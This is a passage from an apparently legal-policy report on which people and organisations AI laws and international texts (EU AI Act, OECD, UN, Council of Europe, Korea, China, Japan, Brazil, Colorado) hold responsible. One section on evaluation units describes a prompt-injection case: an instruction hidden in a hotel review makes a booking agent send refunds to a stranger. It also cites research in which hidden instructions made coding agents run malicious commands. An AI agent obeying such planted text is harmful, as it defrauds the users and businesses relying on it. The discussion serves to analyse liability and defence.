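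According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. The amendments exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that predicts which floor a lift should wait at would normally be excluded, but it would be a safety component if a fault could open the doors onto an empty shaft.

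The amendments moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The manufacturer would still be the main duty-holder, but under that law rather than the Act.

The product-safety approach gives a regulator an identifiable company, a definite moment of release and something to test. It also has established ways of dividing duties along a long supply chain. An importer, for example, has its own duties when the maker is outside the EU. But unlike a toaster, an AI system may behave differently after an update or with a new customer's data, and whether people can oversee it depends partly on who they are. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a think tank on regulation, describes the Act as fitting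 its obligations to the risk of different use cases, but the maker of a flexible tool can't know all of those uses in advance.

The Act partly allows for this. Article 26 lists duties for professional users, which are much less common in product-safety law, and providers must keep monitoring their systems after release. The technical detail remains weak. Phrases such as "effectively oversee" mean little to an engineer without a supporting standard, and the European Parliament and Council gave the late arrival of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

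### Prohibited acts, model duties and disclosure

Article 5, by contrast, prohibits acts without first assigning them to a role. Most of its bans cover "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system for a harmful practice. The maker, the reseller and the user can each break the rule by their own act, and documentation or testing does not make the practice lawful. Some bans cover fewer acts. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which has exceptions, covers only use, so it restricts the police and not the company that sells the equipment.

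The newest prohibition sets separate rules for providers and deployers. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator might be able to produce such images although nobody designed it to, so a ban on every capable system would have covered a large part of the market. The amendments therefore prohibit a provider from releasing a system intended to make such images. They also prohibit a provider from releasing a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images.

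The provider's liability depends on how the system is built and protected, while the deployer's depends on what the deployer was trying to do. An advertising agency could therefore lawfully make shoe adverts with a generator whose provider had broken the law by leaving out safeguards. If the agency used a well-protected generator to make a fake nude image of a celebrity, the agency would be in breach and the provider probably would not.

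The Act's definitions limit Article 5, even though it appears to apply to everyone. The new ban on use refers to "the deployer", a term that excludes personal non-professional activity. A teenager at home who makes such an image of a classmate therefore seems to be outside the ban, though criminal law, which the amendments leave in place, may still apply.

Articles 53 and 55 assign the duties for general-purpose models directly to the provider. Under Article 53, the provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act has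 no equivalent of Article 14 listing qualities that every model must have, and no CE marking for models.

The model triggers these duties, but much of what they regulate is how the company works. The code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance focuses even more on the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code's eighth commitment concerns who inside a company manages systemic risk. The provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must get enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote "a healthy risk culture". This resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid of a model-based trigger and company-wide duties, though the code's duties concern only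 the risks of the company's models.

Article 4, on AI literacy, depends even less on the AI system, because it applies to every provider and deployer whatever the system's risk class. It requires them to support their staff's understanding of AI. The amendments weakened this duty by adding that providers and deployers need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Article 50 divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and they must tell people who are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13 2024* notes.

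The Act mostly assigns each duty to the organisation able to carry it out. If a film studio uses AI software to generate a scene with a dead actor, only the software's maker can build an invisible marker into every output, and only the studio knows where and how audiences will see the scene. Both duties apply, so the studio can't rely on the invisible marker to inform its viewers.

### How another firm becomes the provider

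The European Commission's text of *Article 25* covers firms that change a system, or its label, after the first provider has released it. Any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that does so can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties in Article 16.

The simplest way to become a provider is by rebranding. If a payroll company puts its own name on the software firm's CV tool, it becomes the provider, even if it has never seen the code. Product-safety law treats a supermarket's own-brand toaster similarly, because buyers and inspectors look to the name on the box. The Act lets the two companies allocate the obligations differently by contract, but Article 25 mentions this option only for rebranding.

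A firm also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if it comes after release, the first provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Suppose the supermarket retrains the CV tool on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and the tool begins to mark down applicants with career breaks. If the software firm had not planned for such retraining, the supermarket has probably become the provider. If the software firm had planned for it and assessed its effects, the software firm remains the provider. A new colour scheme would not make the supermarket the provider, because it doesn't affect compliance.

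The last route is a change of purpose that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The supermarket might set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants instead of using the specialist tool. It would then have to carry out a conformity assessment on a system whose inner workings it may not understand. It is less clear whether typing an instruction into the chatbot is enough to "modify the intended purpose". Article 3 ties that purpose to the provider's own materials, so a court might treat the use as misuse rather than a change of purpose. But on that reading, companies could avoid the high-risk rules by using general-purpose products for high-risk work.

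When any of these things happens, the first provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", though it remains responsible for the copies it supplied to others. It must also help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing.

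A first provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That takes one sentence in the terms of service, and most makers of general-purpose chatbots have an obvious reason to include it. The exception is fair to a company that never wanted its product used in recruitment, but it could leave the supermarket with all the duties of a provider and no right under this paragraph to the information it needs to fulfil them.

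Another paragraph of the Act may help, as it requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it to agree in writing on the information, access and assistance that the supplier will give. The amendments added AI models to the list of what such a company might supply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. In April, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final text allows fines for breaches of either paragraph. The second paragraph has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use, but it doesn't cover what a small customer should do if a large supplier refuses to sign.

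For AI safety components in regulated products, the product's manufacturer counts as the provider if the AI is sold or put into service under the manufacturer's name. A lift company that buys door-control AI from a specialist and sells it under its own name would therefore have the provider's obligations.

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and, since the amendments, on the duties of deployers. The Commission does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. It released draft guidelines in May, but *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that these cover only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations would follow. Companies therefore have the amended text but no official examples of, for instance, how much retraining counts as substantial.

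### When the duties apply

Most of the obligations for high-risk systems are not yet binding. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties in Article 50 |
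| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; the marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements and duties for high-risk systems listed by use, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
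| 2 August 2028 | Requirements and duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The last two rows include Articles 8, 14, 16, 25 and 26. The Act's rules on human oversight therefore do not bind the software firm or the supermarket until December 2027. The original dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement on the missing standards and on delays in setting up national authorities.

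The high-risk rules will cover a system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amending regulation's explanatory text applies this exemption to a whole type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones. This gives companies a reason to keep an old design even when a redesign would make it safer. The exemption may end soon for software that its makers revise often, but it could last for years for equipment that they rarely redesign. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

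## Whom do OECD, UN and Council of Europe texts hold responsible?

International organisations developed much of the vocabulary that AI laws now share, including the definition of "AI system" that the EU's AI Act adapts. Their texts hold people, organisations and governments responsible for AI, and none makes an AI system answerable. But they are often vague about which company must answer for a particular harm. Most are also not binding; the main exception is a Council of Europe treaty, which places obligations on states.

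### The OECD's "AI actors"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation defines an AI system as a kind of machine, in terms close to the EU Act's. It defines "AI actors" separately, as "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". The lifecycle runs from planning and data collection, through building and testing, to operation and retirement.

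This group is very wide. In the earlier example of a supermarket that buys a tool for ranking job applicants, the AI actors include the supermarket, the software firm and a contractor that labelled the training data. The recruiter who runs the tool is probably one too, but seems to have no duties under the EU Act. A rejected applicant is only a "stakeholder", a term for every organisation and individual involved in AI or affected by it.

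One of the Recommendation's principles is that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe". Like the invented rule that "systems shall be accurate", it doesn't specify who has to achieve this. The accountability principle assigns that responsibility to AI actors, who should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles and the context. They should also keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, and manage risks in each phase of the lifecycle according to their roles, the context and their "ability to act".

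The Recommendation's closest thing to a rule for dividing responsibility is each actor's ability to act. If the hiring tool marks down parents, the software firm can retrain it, while the supermarket may only be able to stop using it, so the firm should do more. But often several actors could have prevented the harm, and the Recommendation does not rank them. It also does not specify whether they are accountable to a court, a regulator or their customers.

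The Recommendation treats "AI actors" as a subset of stakeholders, who are organisations and individuals. An AI agent would therefore qualify only if "individual" could mean a program, which the drafters can hardly have intended. This applies even to a coding agent that builds and tests a new model, although it plays an active role in that model's lifecycle in the ordinary sense of the words.

The OECD Recommendation is not legally binding. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and other adherents expect them to do their best to implement it. It also calls directly on AI actors to apply the principles, but a company does not break the law by ignoring this call. AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, accordingly classes the text as applying mainly to governments.

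### What the 2023 revision changed, and what legislatures copied

The 2019 definition covered a machine that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023, the OECD Council replaced that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". The new definition also refers to inference from input, which may come from people or machines, and adds "content" to the possible outputs to make clear that it includes generative AI. It also allows for some systems continuing to change after deployment.

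The first of these changes removed the definition's only mention of humans. A chatbot can acquire goals in training that no one wrote down, and under the old wording its developer might have argued that those goals were not "human-defined". The revised definition covered more machines but did not change who was accountable for them. A second revision, in May 2024, moved the text on traceability and risk management into the accountability principle and asked AI actors to cooperate, where appropriate, with their suppliers and with the users of their systems.

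Legislatures have adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system but mostly not its term "AI actors". The EU Act closely follows the revised definition, as do Colorado's AI Act as passed in 2024, Texas's AI statute of 2025 and the general definition of AI that California adopted in 2024. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 still uses the older wording, which refers to human-defined objectives. None of these laws imposes duties on "AI actors" as a class. The EU Act places duties on providers and deployers, for example, and Colorado's Act placed them on developers and deployers.

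One country can copy another's definition of "AI system" without deciding whom to burden, because the definition mostly settles what a law is about. The OECD's explanatory memorandum on the 2023 change describes the definition's goal as articulating what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the Recommendation. The term "AI actors" would be a poor basis for a fine, because it covers everyone with an active role in a system, from the data labeller to the recruiter, and a court could not easily penalise them all without some rule about what each should have done. A company can therefore use a shared definition of "AI system" to judge whether several countries' laws may cover its product, but not whether it has the same duties in each.

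### The OECD's work on agents

The OECD's working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) collects existing definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI" and compares them with the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account, the paper covers 18 sources. All of them mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data or input. This comparison shows how people use the terms, but it doesn't test whether products sold as agents behave as the definitions suggest.

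The paper arrives at two definitions, which *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, repeats:

- AI agents are systems that sense their surroundings and act on them with some autonomy. They use tools where necessary to reach specific goals, and they adjust as inputs and circumstances change.
- Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that can divide up tasks, work together and pursue complex objectives over long periods, with minimal human supervision.

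The travel company's booking agent from the earlier example would be an AI agent. If the hotel chain connected it to a pricing agent and a refund agent, and the three delegated work to one another, the result would be agentic AI. Many people also use "agentic" for a single agent, so a legislature that adopted the narrower meaning would have to state it explicitly. *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, notes that neither term has a universally accepted definition.

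Both definitions describe what the software does, and neither mentions an owner, developer or operator. A scale of four levels of autonomy is the closest the paper comes to discussing the people involved. At the lowest level, the system only recommends an action, and a human decides whether to take it. At the second level, the system acts if a human approves. At the third, it acts unless a human stops it, and at the highest, it acts without any human involvement.

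The human's responsibility does not shrink with each level. If a refund agent needs a clerk's approval, the clerk may have had ten seconds to consider each refund, and the company chose that arrangement. At the highest level, no one approved the individual refund, but someone still chose to let the agent work alone. According to PPC Land, the difference between one agent and several has direct implications for liability, but the OECD paper does not work them out and lists accountability among the subjects that merit further exploration.

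The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), published in September, used interviews to examine how organisations use AI agents in practice. A Korean-language summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), gives the main results. The researchers approached 74 organisations, and 25 agreed to take part, nine of them Japanese. None reported giving an agent unlimited autonomy, and the organisations commonly required human approval for irreversible actions such as making payments or deleting data. Responsibility between organisations remained unresolved. The sample is small and self-selected, and a firm with a badly supervised agent had little reason to take part, so the finding about autonomy may be too reassuring.

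*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares eleven laws and policy frameworks, including the EU Act and the OECD Recommendation. It argues that they all fail in the same structural way, by creating safe harbours, intended or not, for the design decisions that determine whether an agentic system causes harm. This seems only partly right about the Recommendation, which treats anyone who designs an agent's architecture as an AI actor who should manage its risks. It therefore does not exempt those decisions, but it covers everyone involved without giving anyone a specific duty.

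### Four UN texts

Very different United Nations (UN) bodies have produced texts on AI. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in March 2024. An expert body that advised the Secretary-General published *Governing AI for Humanity* that September. The most recent text is the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, which appeared in July 2026.

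| Text | Whom it holds responsible | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | AI actors, according to their role, with final responsibility always on a human or legal person | Not binding; addressed mainly to states |
| Resolution 78/265 | Mainly states, with other stakeholders acting within their own roles | Not binding |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | No one in particular | Expert advice; binds no one |
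| Preliminary Report | No one in particular | Scientific assessment; binds no one |

UNESCO's text is the clearest of the four. It defines "AI actors" as natural and legal persons involved in at least one stage of the AI lifecycle, which excludes software. States should ensure that they can always attribute responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". The word "existing" rules out creating a new kind of person, which fits UNESCO's rejection of AI personhood. Because the text is a recommendation, UNESCO's members must put it before their national authorities and report on what they have done, but they do not have to enact it.

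UNESCO's category of AI actors is also too broad. Its examples include end users as well as programmers and businesses, so a patient who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice could be both the victim and one of the actors who share responsibility. The phrase "according to their role" presumably protects the patient, but national law would have to make that explicit.

Most of the adjectives in Resolution 78/265, such as "safe, secure and trustworthy", describe AI systems, a term it does not define. But its strongest passage calls on states and, where applicable, other stakeholders to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. The resolution only encourages companies to obey the applicable law and follow the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights.

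*Governing AI for Humanity* says that decision-makers are not held accountable for developing, deploying or using systems they do not understand. This identifies the right people in general terms, but the report proposes international institutions rather than liability rules. One proposal was a scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025.

That panel wrote the Preliminary Report. The panel's 40 members serve in their personal capacity, as the United Nations (2026) explained at the launch, and its mandate excludes military AI and policy prescriptions. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN, so it would be wrong to cite its findings as a UN position on who should be liable.

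The panel warns that existing institutions are poorly suited to AI agents that can cause loss "without an identifiable human in the loop". It adds that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to consider whose action it was (attribution) and who could direct or stop the system (operational control). It doesn't specify which company should be held responsible when the action is attributed to one company but another had control of the system.

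### Why a unit of evaluation is not a duty-holder

The Preliminary Report also holds that the right "unit of evaluation" is the whole deployed system, including the tools, environment and users as well as the model. This is sound advice for testing. A model's results can depend heavily on its harness, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed, so testing the model alone can miss much of what a finished product can do.

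The advice covers what an evaluator should examine, but not who must act on the result. Suppose an evaluator tests the whole booking service and finds that a message hidden in a hotel review can make the agent send refunds to a stranger. This danger is realistic, as the panel cites research in which attackers used hidden instructions to make widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The model's developer could train the model to resist such messages, and the travel company could stop the agent from reading reviews while it has access to payments. The payment firm could require a confirmation, or the hotel chain could take the service offline.

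The test shows that the combination is unsafe, but lawmakers still have to assign the task to one of the four companies or divide it among them. They cannot assign it to the deployed system, which has no legal personality and, as the panel describes it, includes the hotel's guests. Engineers likewise test a bridge as a whole, and a contract or a court then determines whether the designer, the steel supplier or the builder pays for a weak joint.

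The choice of unit can still affect who does the work. The model's developer cannot test every product that other firms will build, so a law requiring tests of deployed systems would probably make the travel company or the hotel chain responsible for testing. Neither can retrain the model if it fails. A legislature could require the deployer to test and the developer to correct faults in the model, but it would have to write the developer's duty separately.

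Operational control is a better guide to who holds the duty, though the result can differ for the same technology. The panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse as greatest, though still insufficient, for a proprietary model, and as almost nil once anyone can download the weights. If control alone determined responsibility, a developer could shed most of its responsibility for what happens later by publishing the model. A law would need to impose some duty at release to prevent that.

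### Contracts made by automated systems

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts commercial rules that countries can adopt. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, completed in 2024, has a more precise rule than the texts on AI ethics. It covers computer systems that can act without a human reviewing each step, whether or not they use AI. Under the law, a contract is not invalid merely because such a system made it.

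The model law then attributes the system's actions to a person. If the parties to the contract have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. That person cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

If the hotel chain uses an AI agent to buy supplies and it orders 10,000 towels instead of the 1,000 the chain needed, the linen supplier can still treat the order as the chain's. The supplier doesn't have to find out which company trained the model or whether anyone at the chain saw the order before it was sent. The agent doesn't need rights, money or legal personality for its order to have legal effect.

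A further provision, which a legislature can leave out, limits this result. The supplier cannot rely on the order if the chain could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the chain did not expect it. A supplier might take an order for 10,000 towels as a large chain's bulk purchase, but should call to check an order for a million from a chain with forty rooms. The rule divides the risk according to what each side could have known, and a court doesn't have to decide what the software "intended".

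The attribution rule covers only dealings between the parties to a contract, so it would not determine who compensates a passer-by injured by a delivery robot. It also does not determine whether the chain can recover the cost of the towels from the travel company that supplied the agent, which depends on the contract between them and on other law. It can also be unclear who "uses" a system, for instance when an online marketplace runs agents that negotiate for both buyer and seller. The marketplace's terms would probably settle this under the first step, in the way the marketplace prefers.

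A model law's rules bind contracting parties only where a legislature has enacted them, and the legislature can change the rules before enacting them.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only treaty among these texts. Countries outside Europe can join, and the signatories include the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU.

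The convention copies the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word, but it regulates "activities within the lifecycle" of such systems. Somebody always carries out an activity, such as training a model or using it to decide benefit claims, so the convention can cover the whole lifecycle without listing roles as the EU Act does.

Even so, the convention places its duties on the parties to the treaty, which are states or the EU, rather than on whoever carries out the activity. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to ensure "accountability and responsibility" for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it decides whether the developer, the deployer or someone else is responsible under its national law. Two countries could both comply while making different companies liable for the same system.

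The Council of Europe's AI convention imposes stronger obligations for the public sector. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For other private firms, it must address the risks either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. If a city hired a contractor to assess housing claims with AI, the convention would cover the work directly. Whether the convention's obligations applied to a supermarket's hiring tool would depend on which option the country had chosen. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and national defence is outside its scope.

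The convention will bind only signatories that have ratified it. It enters into force about three months after five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members. This had not happened by the end of 2025. Until it does, a signatory's main obligation, under the general law of treaties, is to avoid defeating the convention's purpose. The European Commission has said that the EU would implement the convention through the AI Act, so the duties of the software firm and the supermarket would come from the Act rather than the treaty.

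## Which organisations do national AI laws and bills name?

National laws have to specify who must act, which the international texts mostly leave open. The main AI laws and bills of South Korea, China, Japan, Brazil and the US state of Colorado all name people and organisations, and none gives a duty to a machine. They differ on whether the firm that builds a system, the firm that adapts it or the firm that uses it should have most of the duties, so the same company can have many duties in one country and none in another.

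### South Korea's "AI business operators"

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, places duties on the "AI business operator". A translation by NYCU, a university in Taiwan, defines this as a "corporation, organization, individual, or national institution" doing business related to the AI industry. CSET's English translation of the statute, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines an AI system as one that "infers results such as predictions, recommendations, and decisions" with varying autonomy, which is close to the OECD's definition.

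South Korea's AI Basic Act distinguishes two kinds of operator. An "AI developer" develops AI and provides it to others, while an "AI-using business operator" offers products or services that run on a developer's AI. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives OpenAI and the search company Naver as examples of AI developers, and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on top of AI models, as an example of an AI-using business operator. The Act also defines "users", who receive AI products or services, and "affected persons", whose lives, safety or basic rights the AI affects.

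The term "AI-using business operator" is misleading because it excludes many businesses that use AI. Shin & Kim explain that a company counts as a user, not an operator, if it only puts AI output into its own content, such as by making a video with OpenAI's Sora. Under the EU Act, the film studio in the earlier example would have to tell its audience that the scene with the dead actor was AI-generated. In South Korea, the company offering the video generator would have to label the scene, and the studio seems to have no such duty.

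The statute itself hardly divides the work between the two kinds of operator. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, written before the Act took effect, noted that the duties applied to both, whatever their part in a system's life. The government made the division later, through a presidential decree and a set of guidelines. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the result, although the guidelines are not legally binding:

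- Only the AI-using operator has to tell people that a product uses AI and label what it generates.
- Only the developer has the safety duties for the most powerful models. These are models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations that are also state of the art and could have widespread, significant effects on life, safety or basic rights.
- Both have duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in a listed area such as health care, hiring or lending. The developer has to build an emergency stop, for example, and the operator has to make sure that its staff can use it.

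Under the guidelines, whether a system is "high-impact" also depends partly on how people use it. If someone with proper authority really reviews the output and makes the final decision, the system generally falls outside the category. It is more likely to fall inside if the review is only a formality. Two supermarkets could therefore buy the same tool for ranking job applicants, and only the one whose recruiter barely checks the rankings would have a high-impact system. The firm that sells the tool may not know how carefully each customer reviews the output.

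Park (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University, criticises the division of duties in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, arguing that the ministry's rules changed whom the Act protects. The original design protected affected persons from both developers and deployers. The rules now protect "users" from the companies that supply them, and these users include businesses that deploy AI on other people. On that reading, the Act treats the supermarket as a customer in need of protection and gives the rejected applicant, who has the most to lose, no claim to the supermarket's care. Park also objects that developers must protect sophisticated companies that often have more control over how a system operates than the developers do.

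Eichen reads the rules as more demanding for businesses in the middle of the chain, since any firm that provides services with off-the-shelf AI can be an AI-using operator. A bank that scores loan applicants might be a user of the scoring tool or an operator providing a financial service with it. Lawmakers may clarify this, because a presidential council has called for amendments to the Act. The amendments due to take effect in July 2026 seem to have other aims. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) describes provisions on public procurement, vulnerable groups and support for start-ups.

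The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $21,000). According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death.

### China, Japan and Brazil

China has no general AI law. A group of scholars drafted one in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies regulate particular services, with rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), "deep synthesis" such as deepfakes (January 2023), generative AI services (August 2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025).

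China's measures on generative AI cover models and related technology that can generate text, images, audio, video or other content. A "provider" is any organisation or individual that uses this technology to offer a service, including through a programming interface that other firms build on. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that builds a chatbot only for its own staff, however capable the chatbot is. A provider that does serve the public has the responsibilities of a producer of online content, so it is at least partly responsible if a customer gets a chatbot to produce banned text.

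China's deep-synthesis rules also name "technical supporters", who supply the technology behind a service and may never deal with the public. China goes further than the other jurisdictions in placing duties on ordinary people. Anyone who posts AI-generated content on an online platform must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge the labels on such content. A teenager who posts a synthetic video for fun must therefore declare it in China, but would not be a deployer under the EU Act.

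Japan's AI law gives responsibilities to the state, local governments, research institutions, businesses that use AI and citizens, but it imposes few binding requirements. The Government of Japan's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), which translates as the act on promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology, took effect on 4 June 2025. It defines that technology as whatever is needed to replace human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, together with the information systems that use it to turn inputs into outputs. Businesses must cooperate with government measures and should try to make active use of AI, and citizens should try to take an interest in it. Park classes the Act as "soft law", which relies on guidance and cooperation rather than penalties.

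Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 places duties on *agentes de inteligência artificial*, literally "AI agents", by which it means people and organisations rather than software. In the version the Senate approved in December 2024, they are the developers, distributors and appliers of AI systems, each of which may be a natural or legal person, public or private. An applier uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, much like a deployer in the EU. If a Brazilian hotel chain licensed the booking agent from the earlier example, the software would be the "system", and the travel company and the hotel chain would be the "agents".

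The original 2023 bill named only two kinds of agent, suppliers and operators. The Senate's version separates distributors from developers, which matters for resellers that do not work on the code. It also excludes individuals who use AI for purely private and non-economic purposes. The bill is not law. Park's 2026 article lists it as under review in the Chamber of Deputies, which could still change these definitions.

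### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the legislature first delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, while industry criticised the law and a challenge reached federal court. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

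Colorado's 2024 law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as whether to hire someone. It required developers and deployers doing business in the state to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. As MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* points out, "developer" also included a firm that intentionally and substantially modified someone else's system.

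Colorado's replacement law still names developers and deployers, but it changes their duties and covers "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) explains that the technology must process personal data and generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and that the law applies when these outputs "materially influence" a consequential decision. A program that ranks job applicants would be covered if recruiters relied on the ranking, but one that only corrects the spelling in job adverts would not.

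Firms will have less to do. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that annual impact assessments have gone too. Duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping remain, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The software firm and the supermarket are thus still the named parties, but the law now regulates mainly what they document and tell people, and much less how carefully they prevent a biased result. (Other laws against discrimination still apply.)

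Colorado's new AI law voids contract terms that indemnify a company for its own violations, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. A large software firm therefore can't make a small customer agree to pay the firm's penalties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) said in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay it.

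The table compares the laws as they stood in December 2026. For China it uses the measures on generative AI and on labelling.

| Law and status | Machine definition | Named duty-holders | Main trigger | Duties on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act: in force, fines mostly deferred | AI-based system that infers results affecting real or virtual environments | AI developers and AI-using business operators | Generative AI, high-impact AI, or a very large amount of training compute | None; the Act treats them as people to protect |
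| China, measures on generative AI and labelling: in force | Models and technology that can generate content | Service providers; also platforms and users for labelling | Offering a service to the public; posting generated content | Yes, they must declare generated content that they post |
| Japan, AI promotion act: in force, no penalties | Technology that replaces human cognition, inference and judgement | Governments, research bodies, businesses and citizens | Researching or using AI | Only an appeal to take an interest and cooperate |
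| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023: passed by the Senate only | Machine-based system that infers how to generate results | Developers, distributors and appliers, together called "AI agents" | A role in supplying or using a system, with more duties at higher risk | None for purely private use |
| Colorado, 2024 law: replaced before it took effect | Machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs | Developers and deployers | A system that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | None |
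| Colorado, SB 26-189: due to apply from January 2027 | Technology that processes personal data to generate outputs such as predictions | Developers and deployers | Output that materially influences a consequential decision | None |

The three laws define AI systems in similar terms but use different names for the organisations that use them. A supermarket using a hiring tool would be an "applier" in Brazil, would have been a "deployer" under Colorado's first law, and may be only a "user" in South Korea.

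### Developer, adapter or user

All these laws are actor-centred in that they assign duties by role. Lawmakers must choose where along the supply chain to put the heaviest duty. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by the computer scientist Benjamin Laufer in Fast Company Middle East, uses the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. A large AI company trains the underlying model, a medical software firm adapts it, and a hospital uses the product.

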